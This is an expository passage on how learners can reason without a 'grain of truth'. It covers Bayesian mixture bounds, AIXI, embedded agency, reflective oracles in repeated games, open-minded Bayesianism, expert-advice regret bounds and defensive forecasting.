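# Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism as ways to learn without a grain of truth

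## Bayesian learning and what a grain of truth guarantees

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible descriptions of the world, gives each one a probability, and updates those probabilities as observations come in. The method has strong guarantees, but nearly all of them require the true description to be on the list with a probability above zero. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. An agent that is smaller than the world it lives in, or that deals with others who are modelling it, has little reason to expect the condition to hold.

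Researchers built logical induction and infra-Bayesianism for learning without a grain of truth. In logical induction, probabilities are the prices in a simulated betting market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis may describe only part of the world, and the agent picks the behaviour with the best worst case. Both frameworks modify the ordinary Bayesian learner, so this section begins with that learner's guarantees.

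### The learner and its environment

An environment is whatever produces the learner's observations, possibly in response to its actions. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the idea with a bird that has three levers. Stepping on a lever is an action, and seeing seeds or no seeds is an observation. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. Formally, an environment is a function that takes a history and the next action and returns a probability for each possible observation. It can have a memory. For example, one lever might always give seeds unless it was the last one the bird stepped on, in which case it gives seeds half the time.

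A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history, such as "always step on lever 3." Each observation has a reward, and a policy's score is the sum of the rewards it earns, usually with later rewards counting for less so that the sum stays finite over an endless future. Regret is the reward that a stated benchmark would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. The usual benchmark is the best policy for the true environment.

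The learner doesn't know the true environment. It has a hypothesis class, which is the set of environments it can consider, and a prior, which gives each one a weight, with the weights summing to one. After each observation, the learner multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the weights so that they again sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of zero, its weight will remain zero whatever the learner observes.

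A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is in the hypothesis class, and unrealizable if it isn't. Realizability is equivalent to having a grain of truth when the prior gives every member of the class nonzero weight.

### The mixture bound

A learner that only predicts sees a sequence of symbols one at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Log loss scores each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the learner gave to the symbol that then appeared. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. These losses are in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so the total loss is −ln of the probability the learner gave to the entire sequence at the outset.

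A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, using the posterior as weights. Over a whole sequence x this is the same as averaging with the prior weights:

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x)

Here w(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h, h(x) is the probability h gives to x, and ξ is the Bayesian mixture. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. If μ is the true environment and its prior weight is w, then

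ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x)

and, taking −ln of both sides,

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w).

The left side is the learner's total log loss, and the right side is the loss of someone who knew the truth from the start, plus a constant. With a prior weight of 1/1000, the constant is ln 1000, about 6.9 nats, however long the sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines a grain of truth by the same inequality. One distribution has a grain of truth with respect to a second if, for some constant c above zero, the first gives every finite string at least c times the probability that the second gives it.

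A fixed bound of 6.9 nats over an endless sequence severely limits how wrong the learner can be. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and the learner always guesses the symbol it thinks most likely. Whenever it guesses wrong, it had given the right symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can never drop below 1/1000. Ten halvings would bring it to 1/1024, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes over the entire sequence.

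For random environments the right measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Written KL(P, Q), it is the extra log loss that someone predicting with Q should expect to pay, compared with someone predicting with P, when P really generates the data:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. By the mixture bound, the expected divergence from the truth to the learner, summed over all time, stays below 6.9 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, each step where the learner's probability for the next symbol is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats to this sum in expectation, so the expected number of such steps is at most 6.9/0.02, or about 345.

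The learner's beliefs about the distant future also become accurate. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if a learner has a grain of truth, or meets a slightly weaker condition, its probabilities converge to the true ones for every event, including events that no finite amount of data could settle. Leike's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If no non-black raven will ever turn up, the learner's probability for the hypothesis tends to one, even though it has seen only finitely many ravens at any time. The environment need not be stationary, that is, follow the same statistics throughout. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, it may even contain other agents that are learning, provided the learner's mixture includes that environment.

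The proof of the bound doesn't assume that μ is true, so it works for any hypothesis in the class. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in each. The learner never does worse than expert h by more than ln(1/w(h)), whatever the world is like. A grain of truth guarantees that one of the experts is perfect. Without it, the learner still does almost as well as its best expert, but even that expert may predict very badly.

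### Predicting well and acting well

When the learner also acts, the natural Bayesian approach is to follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward under the mixture. A grain of truth guarantees less for this policy than one might hope.

Marcus Hutter, who founded much of this theory, has a two-world example that shows why. In the first world, going left on the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. In the second world, the outcomes are swapped. The agent assigns a prior of 0.4 to the first world and 0.6 to the second, so the Bayes-optimal policy goes right. If the first world is the real one, the agent is now in hell permanently, with the largest regret the problem allows, even though the truth had a prior weight of 0.4. After one observation the agent knows which world it is in, but it can't use that knowledge to escape. Learning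 theorists call a state like this a trap.

The example fits Leike's general theorem that a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth comes to estimate correctly the value of the policy it follows. The agent need not learn the value of actions it never takes, so it can forever avoid an option that it wrongly thinks is bad. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) makes the same point about agents facing other agents. Where one wrong move can do permanent damage, the Bayes-optimal agent avoids moves it thinks are dangerous and may never explore enough to overcome a bad prior.

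Thompson sampling is a partial repair. The agent repeatedly draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were real. This randomness makes the agent explore. Leike proves that the value of this policy converges to the value of the best one and that, if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its regret grows more slowly than time. Both results still assume that the true environment is in the class.

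### The largest standard classes

If the guarantees depend on the truth being in the class, the obvious move is to make the class enormous, as Ray Solomonoff did for prediction in 1964. His construction feeds random coin flips, as a program, to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs whose output starts with x. Shorter programs get more weight, and every program that fits the data stays in the sum.

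Some programs stop printing after a while, so the probabilities M gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure, and M is the universal semimeasure.

M gets its name because it has a grain of truth with respect to every lower semicomputable semimeasure. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines a function as lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below, though it may never be possible to tell how close the approximation is. Every computable probability distribution qualifies. The mixture bound then applies with a weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the distribution's shortest description. For a 1,000-bit description, the learner's total log loss is at most about 693 nats higher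 than that of someone who knew the true distribution. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, the learner makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, by the halving argument.

These bounds are strong for a method that assumes so little, but no program can compute M. The value of K also depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike notes that the difference between machines, though constant, can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all of them. M makes few mistakes on a computable sequence, but its confidence in the next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

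AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the same idea to an agent that acts. It is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software for experimenting with such agents, describes this class of environments as "the largest model class we can" use.

It still leaves out most of what is mathematically possible. Wyeth and colleagues give the counting argument informally: a deterministic strategy with two actions and nothing to observe is just an infinite string of zeros and ones, and almost no such string can be produced by a program. Many of these omissions are harmless. For example, a coin's chance of heads might be an incomputable number r. M gives probability zero to the event that the frequency of heads converges to exactly r, so it never fully agrees with the truth. But it contains coins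 with rational biases arbitrarily close to r, and Leike shows that its predictions go wrong only a vanishing fraction of the time. Here, something a bit weaker than a grain of truth is enough for good prediction.

Other omissions do real harm. For any predictor Q, there is a sequence that always continues with whichever of two symbols Q gives the lower probability, or with either one if they are tied. Q then loses at least 0.69 nats on every symbol forever, while someone who knew the sequence would lose nothing. If Q is M, no program can print this sequence, so M has no hypothesis that matches it. AIXI has a similar problem. Leike proves that it isn't even limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce guesses that eventually settle on what AIXI would do. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's hypothesis class. According to Leike and colleagues,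 this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI makes sense of rational learning only by making the agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about, which no agent living inside that world can be. Their objection doesn't depend on the physical universe being uncomputable. It may well be computable, and Leike sees no evidence that it isn't.

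### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A coin example can show what happens to a Bayesian learner when none of its hypotheses is true. The learner has two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.25 and that it lands heads with probability 0.75, and gives each a prior weight of one half. The coin is actually fair.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds after any number of flips are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. In 100 flips of a fair coin, a gap of 10 is typical, such as 55 heads and 45 tails. The odds are then 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. The learner is almost certain that the fair coin is heavily biased, and its probability for another head is 0.75 to four decimal places.

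This learner predicts the correct probability, 0.5, only when it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, because only then does it weight its two hypotheses equally. When the counts differ by one, it predicts 0.625 or 0.375, and when they differ by two, it predicts 0.7 or 0.3. The chance of equal counts falls from about 8 percent after 100 flips to 0.8 percent after 10,000, so more data makes the correct prediction less likely. The learner never settles on either hypothesis, because the difference between the counts is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often. Its posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

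The mixture bound holds throughout, so the learner's total log loss stays within ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the better of its two hypotheses. But both hypotheses lose an average of 0.144 nats more per flip than someone who knows the coin is fair, and over a long run the learner falls behind at the same rate. If the prior had contained even a very small grain of truth, with a weight of 1/1000 on the fair coin and the rest split equally between the other two hypotheses, the fair coin would have a posterior of about 94 percent after the same 55 heads and 45 tails.

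Suppose the learner can bet before each flip by buying a ticket on heads or tails, which costs 0.60 and pays 1 if it wins. Whenever heads are ahead, the learner puts the chance of heads at 0.625 or more and buys that ticket, and it does the same for tails when they are ahead. Each purchase loses 0.10 on average. In 10,000 flips, heads and tails will be tied before only about 80 of them, so the learner buys a ticket nearly every time and its expected loss is about 990. Relative to never betting, its regret grows in proportion to the number of flips.

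### Which false hypothesis wins

The posterior keeps swinging because 0.25 and 0.75 are equally far from 0.5. If the real coin instead lands heads 51 percent of the time, the log odds drift in favour of 0.75 by about 0.022 nats per flip. The learner eventually settles on a probability of 0.75 for heads, although the true probability is 0.51.

The same reasoning covers any two hypotheses and any source of independent, identically distributed observations. By the law of large numbers, the log odds between the hypotheses move at a rate equal to the difference in their Kullback-Leibler divergences from the truth, so the posterior comes to favor the closer one. Robert Berk extended this to general hypothesis classes in 1966, showing that under regularity conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. When those conditions fail, the posterior may not concentrate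 this way. In 2017 Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated ordinary linear regression on data whose noise varied in size, with a model that assumed constant noise, and the posterior moved to worse and worse models as the data grew.

Even when the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, that hypothesis may be of little use for making decisions. Log loss depends on how well a hypothesis predicts every detail of an observation, while a decision may depend on only one of them. Suppose the agent observes two independent binary facts each day. The first is true on 90 percent of days and doesn't matter to the agent. The second is true on 60 percent of days and determines which of two bets pays. Hypothesis A gives them probabilities of 90 and 40 percent, and hypothesis B gives them 50 and 60 percent. A's divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats a day and B's is 0.37, so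 after a month the odds in favour of A are typically in the thousands to one. The agent then bets on the less likely side every day, because B, which favours the right side, has almost no weight left.

Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong without realizability. Probabilities may be badly calibrated, as with the coin learner, whose 75 percent predictions come true half the time. Estimates of averages and of hidden variables may be arbitrarily far off, and the learner may get the causal structure of its environment wrong. AIXI's predictive loss is still bounded relative to that of every computable predictor, even when the world is not computable. Its actions have no similar guarantee, because the known optimality results all assume that the true environment is in the class.

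## Why the true environment falls outside the hypothesis class

The true environment can fall outside an agent's hypothesis class for two separate reasons. The agent may lack the computing power to work out what a correct description of its world predicts. Any agent that is part of its world has this problem. The world may also react to the agent's predictions, so that no prediction the agent settles on can be right. This happens as soon as two agents try to predict each other.

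### An agent inside its world

AIXI is like someone playing a video game, who looks at a screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Demski and Garrabrant call this player Alexei and compare him with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would fill her memory and leave no room to model anything else.

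A description can be far shorter than the thing it describes. A few lines of code can generate an enormous universe, and a program can contain its own source code. Emmy could therefore store the exact laws and starting conditions of her world, as Demski and Garrabrant accept. But she can't work out everything that follows from them. Suppose she has time for a million steps of computation before each decision. To find out what her world does next by running its description, she would have to simulate her own million steps as well as everything around her, which would take more than a million steps.

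Emmy therefore can't compute how probable her latest observation was under the true hypothesis, so she can't update that hypothesis's weight. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs, which logical induction attempts to handle.

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb (2025) uses "irreflexivity" for the principle that an agent can't specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own. She applies it to agents that modify themselves and to agents that model each other. If an agent called Omega has a perfect model of another agent, Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because Bob's model would include a perfect model of Bob himself.

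A commenter on Gelb's essay asked whether a learner has to run a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose there are two hypotheses about an unknown function that assigns a number to every network of points and links. Under the first, the number is the size of the largest group of points that all link to each other. Under the second, it is the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose which network to ask about can pick one with 50 points that all link to each other. The answer is 50 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so a single question is enough to tell which is true.

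Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived. The commenter considered it extremely implausible that anyone could, in practice, specify a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. This is a plausibility judgement rather than a theorem, though a realistic counterexample is hard to picture.

Leaving the exact truth out of the hypothesis class doesn't always matter. Gelb considers a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. It predicts with Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (heads seen + 1)/(flips seen + 2). If the flips simply alternate between heads and tails, the prediction tends to 1/2, which misses the pattern but gets the long-run frequency right. If the flips instead come in runs of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction never settles. At the end of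 each long run, the learner gives about 2/3 probability to the side that won't appear at all in the next run, which is twice as long.

### Worlds that react to predictions

More computing power would help Emmy with a world that is merely complicated, but it would not help in another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, in which someone wants to draw an accurate map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to build the road so that the map is wrong. Whatever the mapmaker draws will be false, for much the same reason that "this sentence is not true" can't be consistently true or false.

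Gelb's example of a reacting world involves a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent will accept even though together they are sure to lose. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and Bob thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega asks him one of the questions, and he can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob assumes that his bet has no effect on the right answer. Whatever he believes about how Omega picks the question, he must give either yes or no a probability of at least one half. He expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on that answer, so he always bets.

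Omega can predict both the right answers and Bob's answers. Bob has a 1/4 chance of being right on both questions, and otherwise Omega asks him one he will get wrong. His actual expected payoff is 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

Gelb's infra-Bayesian agent, Ingrid, avoids the loss. Her hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that covers every way Omega might pick the question, and she judges each option by its worst case in that set. Any choice of bets has a negative worst case, while refusing is worth zero, so she refuses.

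The example proves less than the name "Dutch book" suggests, because Bob wins a quarter of the time, so he isn't certain to lose any particular round, and Omega profits from knowing things that Bob doesn't. Bob's losses also depend heavily on his assumption about cause and effect. A Bayesian whose hypotheses included "any bet I place loses three times in four" would come to believe it after enough rounds and stop betting. Gelb acknowledges this way out, but notes that it requires Bob to believe in an odd causal structure.

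Bob could also toss a coin that Omega can't predict. He would then be right half the time on either question and gain 5 cents a round on average. But a Bayesian never sees a reason to prefer the coin, because by its own calculations some fixed answer is always at least as good. The example proves that a Bayesian with a sensible-looking prior can lose money forever to an opponent who predicts it.

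### Two players who learn about each other

In game theory, each player's environment includes the other players, so a grain of truth means giving some weight to the policies they really follow. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player sees all past moves, knows their own payoffs, has a prior over the others' policies and plays a best reply to those beliefs. As Wyeth and colleagues restate the theorem, if everyone's prior has a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

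Some small classes satisfy the condition. Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For each round t, the class contains the policy that cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, then defects forever. It also contains the policy that never defects first. For any prior a player has over these policies, one of them is a best reply. The player cooperates until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, then defects first.

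But Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the class is enough to put the Bayes-optimal policy outside it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty is general, and matching pennies illustrates why. In each round, Ann and Ben each lay down a penny. Ann wins if the pennies show the same side, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each player cares only about the current round and has a prior over deterministic policies for the other. Ann's best reply is to show the side she thinks Ben is more likely to show, and Ben's is to show the opposite of the side he thinks Ann is more likely to show. With a fixed rule for ties, both best replies are also deterministic policies.

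Now suppose each player's policy has a weight of 1/1000 in the other's prior. By the halving argument, a learner with that much weight on a deterministic truth makes at most nine wrong guesses. Ann loses only when she guesses wrong, so she loses at most nine rounds, and the same is true of Ben. But every round has a loser, so 19 rounds would produce 19 losses, when the two players can have at most 18 between them. Smaller weights only delay the contradiction, so at least one player's policy must be missing from the other's prior. Adding the missing policy doesn't help, because the best reply then changes.

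Nachbar's theorem extends this beyond deterministic policies. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, the theorem applies to repeated games like matching pennies, where no move is always at least as good as the others and it is a disadvantage to have to show one's move first. In such a game, no class of policies can meet all four of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of the moves, give another policy in the class.
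- For every randomizing policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomizing policy plays with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

If Ann and Ben both toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing policy, and this is the game's only equilibrium. But a Bayesian player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play heads or tails is indifferent between the two, and has no more reason to toss a coin than to play heads every time. Dean Foster and Peyton Young strengthened this objection in 2001 by shifting each payoff by a small random real number. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players never randomize, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

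### A class that contains its own best replies

Marcus Hutter included the grain of truth problem among his open questions in 2009. The problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that same class. Leike and colleagues solved a version of it in 2016 using reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the year before.

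If Ann predicts Ben by running his program, and Ben's program also runs Ann's, neither ever finishes. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions programs can't answer on their own. Demski and Garrabrant explain that ordinary oracles form a hierarchy, because an oracle that can tell whether ordinary programs halt can't tell whether programs that consult it halt. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it, and it avoids contradiction by answering some of them at random.

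A question to the oracle is, roughly, whether a program T that may toss coins outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. In Leike and colleagues' definition, the oracle must answer yes if T outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. If neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. This happens when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and it can also happen when T sometimes runs forever without output.

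A program can ask a reflective oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong, because the program always does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may randomize in that case. No other probability works, so every reflective oracle must answer this question yes with probability 1/2.

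Leike and colleagues then build their class in three steps. First, they take every program that can consult the oracle and turn each program's outputs into proper probabilities. Asking the oracle about the same program with different values of p narrows down the chance that it outputs a 1, as in a binary search. When a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers divide the missing probability between 0 and 1, so the gaps in Solomonoff's semimeasure don't arise.

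Second, they show that a Bayesian mixture over all these programs is itself one of them, so a learner can use the mixture as its beliefs without leaving the class.

The third step is to choose actions. The value of an action here is the discounted future reward it leads to, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can estimate the values of two actions a and b as precisely as it likes, but if they are equal, no finite estimate will reveal it. So the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

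½ + ½ · (value of a − value of b)

and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and then the agent's choice is random as well. This policy is Bayes-optimal and needs nothing except a program and the oracle, so it belongs to the class. An environment that contains such an agent is also in the class.

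This is also how the construction avoids the impossibility results. In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers provide the coin tosses that Ann and Ben had no reason to make themselves. The class fails one of Nachbar's four conditions, the one about deterministic policies. Wyeth and colleagues prove this by numbering all the programs and defining a policy that, in round t, plays the opposite of the oracle's answer about program t. Every deterministic policy is on the list, so each one at some point makes a move that this policy never makes.

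They reply to Foster and Young that the class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also influence the exact probabilities enough to make two actions tie. This is a fair reply for games with computable payoffs, but it means the solution depends on exact ties.

### What players with the oracle learn to do

If the players also have to discover what game they are in, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which neither player knows that the game is matching pennies. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, and Ben always plays heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. Ben could win every round by playing the opposite of Ann's pattern. But each player's prior assigns a very high probability to getting zero reward forever if they depart from their current policy. Neither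 player ever does, so their play stays far from an equilibrium even though their priors include the truth.

Thompson sampling solves this by making the players explore. In any computable game, if all the players use it over the oracle's class, then for any ε, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best reply tends to one.

The 2016 results concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games, which left Kalai and Lehrer's original question partly open. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof for ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game with computable payoffs. Each player models every opponent with a mixture over the whole class and plays a best reply, and their play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up playing heads and tails at random, about equally often. Wyeth and colleagues also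 drop the condition that all the players know the others are Bayesian, which the earlier paper had claimed was necessary.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that one is limit-computable, using a search that a computer could run. The search puts all possible questions in order and keeps a list of approximate answers to the first k. To check that the list is consistent so far, it only needs to run each program for at most k steps. It then adds the next question and refines the approximations, backtracking when no consistent extension exists. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search eventually stops revising its early choices, and the answers converge. But nobody running the search can tell how close the current answers are to their limits.

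A second limitation is that all players must use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can give different answers where their definition leaves the answer open, and the proofs need the players' calculations about one another to be consistent. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

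Predicting oneself is an easier case, since an agent can reasonably use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them as AIXI does. Their convergence results assumed that the agent's policy was in the class of policies it considers, and Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that satisfies this assumption.

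*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction by having each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent's own actions. Reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth. The agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two identical copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where the Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. These agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The equilibrium that accurate predictors reach therefore depends on whether they treat their own actions as evidence.

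Reflective oracles let an agent reason about others as powerful as itself, but they don't make it smaller than its world. Demski and Garrabrant note that, unlike Emmy, their example of an agent embedded in its world, this agent still needs unlimited processing power and still knows every consequence of its beliefs.

### Adding hypotheses along the way

A more modest approach is to start with a short list of hypotheses and add new ones as people think of them. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea in 2016 and called it open-minded Bayesianism. Their learner can reserve some weight for a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for everything nobody has thought of yet. A new hypothesis takes part of this weight. The learner then updates on how well it fits the data so far, as if it had been on the list from the beginning.

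Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide, in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, proved that a learner of this kind can fail to converge to the truth even after the true hypothesis is on its list. For example, suppose a coin is fair and the learner starts with nearly all its weight on that hypothesis. After 20 flips, someone proposes that the sequence consists of the 20 results seen so far, followed by heads forever. This hypothesis gives the past data a probability of 1, while the fair coin gives it about one in a million. Even with a prior weight of only 1/1000, the new hypothesis ends up favored by about 1,000 to 1, and the learner becomes almost certain that the next flip will be heads.

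The first tail refutes the new hypothesis, but somebody can then propose another that fits all the results so far. Giving later hypotheses less weight doesn't necessarily help. If a new one arrives every 20 flips with half the prior weight of the last, the 20 extra results it fits still improve its odds against the fair coin by a factor of about a million. The learner therefore keeps abandoning the fair-coin hypothesis, which is true and was on its list from the start.

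Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this with a forward-looking version, in which a new hypothesis gets no credit for fitting data already known when it was proposed. In the coin example, the new hypothesis enters with a weight of 1/1000 and keeps that weight until the next flip, and a single tail eliminates it. If successive new hypotheses take shares of 1/1000, 1/2000, 1/4000 and so on, they lower the older hypotheses' log weights by only about 0.002 nats in total, so the fair coin keeps almost exactly the same mixture bound. A true hypothesis proposed late gets a similar bound.

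This bound applies only after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. It also assumes that the learner can compute what the hypothesis predicts, which Emmy can't do for the true description of her own world.

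## What can be guaranteed when no hypothesis is true

A learner without a true hypothesis can still have guarantees, though not that it will find the truth. It can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best of a given list of experts, or to make forecasts that nobody can profit by betting against. If it has a hypothesis that is correct but describes only part of the environment, it can be guaranteed the reward that this partial knowledge makes possible.

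### Keeping up with the best expert

Suppose N experts each recommend something in every round, and the learner then finds out how much loss each recommendation would have caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert can be a hypothesis, a person or a fixed rule such as "always bet on heads." Regret after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus that of the expert with the lowest total. An agnostic guarantee bounds this regret for every possible sequence of losses.

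The standard method gives expert i a weight proportional to

exp(−η · L(i))

where L(i) is the expert's total loss so far and η is a positive number that determines how fast the learner gives up on experts who do badly. In each round the learner picks an expert at random, using the weights as probabilities, and follows the recommendation. If η is √(8 ln N / T), the learner's expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2).

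The proof tracks W, the sum of exp(−η · L(i)) over all the experts. W starts at N and never falls below the best expert's own term, exp(−η · L*), where L* is that expert's final loss. By Hoeffding's lemma, a round in which the learner's expected loss is ℓ multiplies W by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). If the learner's expected losses add up to L, then

exp(−η · L*) ≤ N · exp(−η · L + η²T/8)

and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. After a million rounds it is less than 0.002 per round.

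Some loss functions allow bounds that don't grow with time. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) proves a bound of ln N for log loss and (ln N)/2 for squared error. The log loss bound is the mixture bound again. When η is 1, exp(−L(i)) is the probability that expert i gave to the data, so the weighting rule is Bayes' rule with equal priors.

For betting, the weighting rule is much safer than the Bayesian learner in the earlier coin example, whose expected loss was about 990 over 10,000 flips. The rule needs no hypothesis about the coin. It can instead weight three experts, who always buy heads, always buy tails and never buy. Its expected loss is then at most about 74 more than the best expert's, and so at most about 74 in total, because the expert who never buys loses nothing.

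The learner needs to randomize. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and an opponent always chooses the bit that makes the learner wrong. A deterministic learner is wrong in every round, while one of the two experts is wrong at most half the time. The bound therefore assumes that the opponent can't see the learner's random choice before setting the losses for that round.

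Nor can any algorithm ensure in advance, as Perdomo and Recht emphasize, that the best expert will be a good one.

### Forecasts that no bettor can beat

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Let p(t) be the forecast for day t, and let y(t) be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration requires that, for every value α,

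(1/T) · Σ (y(t) − p(t)) → 0

where the sum is over the days up to T on which the forecast was α. The definition doesn't mention a true probability of rain, so it applies to any sequence of weather.

Philip Dawid described weather that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated for. It rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can still be calibrated, as long as the weather can't depend on the random choice. The alternative is to relax the test by pooling nearby forecasts smoothly, so that 49.9 and 50.1 percent count as nearly the same. Foster and Hart (2022) explain in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* that deterministic forecasts can always pass this relaxed test.

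In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer obtain such forecasts from a betting game. In each round, a bettor first announces the number of tickets S(p) she would buy at every possible price p, where a negative number means she sells. The forecaster then names the price. Each ticket pays y, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so the bettor gains S(p) · (y − p).

If S is continuous, the forecaster can always name a price at which she gains nothing. If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster names that price and she doesn't trade. Otherwise S must be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. If it is positive, the forecaster names a price of 1, and she pays 1 for tickets worth at most 1. If it is negative, the forecaster names a price of 0, and she sells her tickets for nothing. *Continuous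 and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the essential idea to Leonid Levin.

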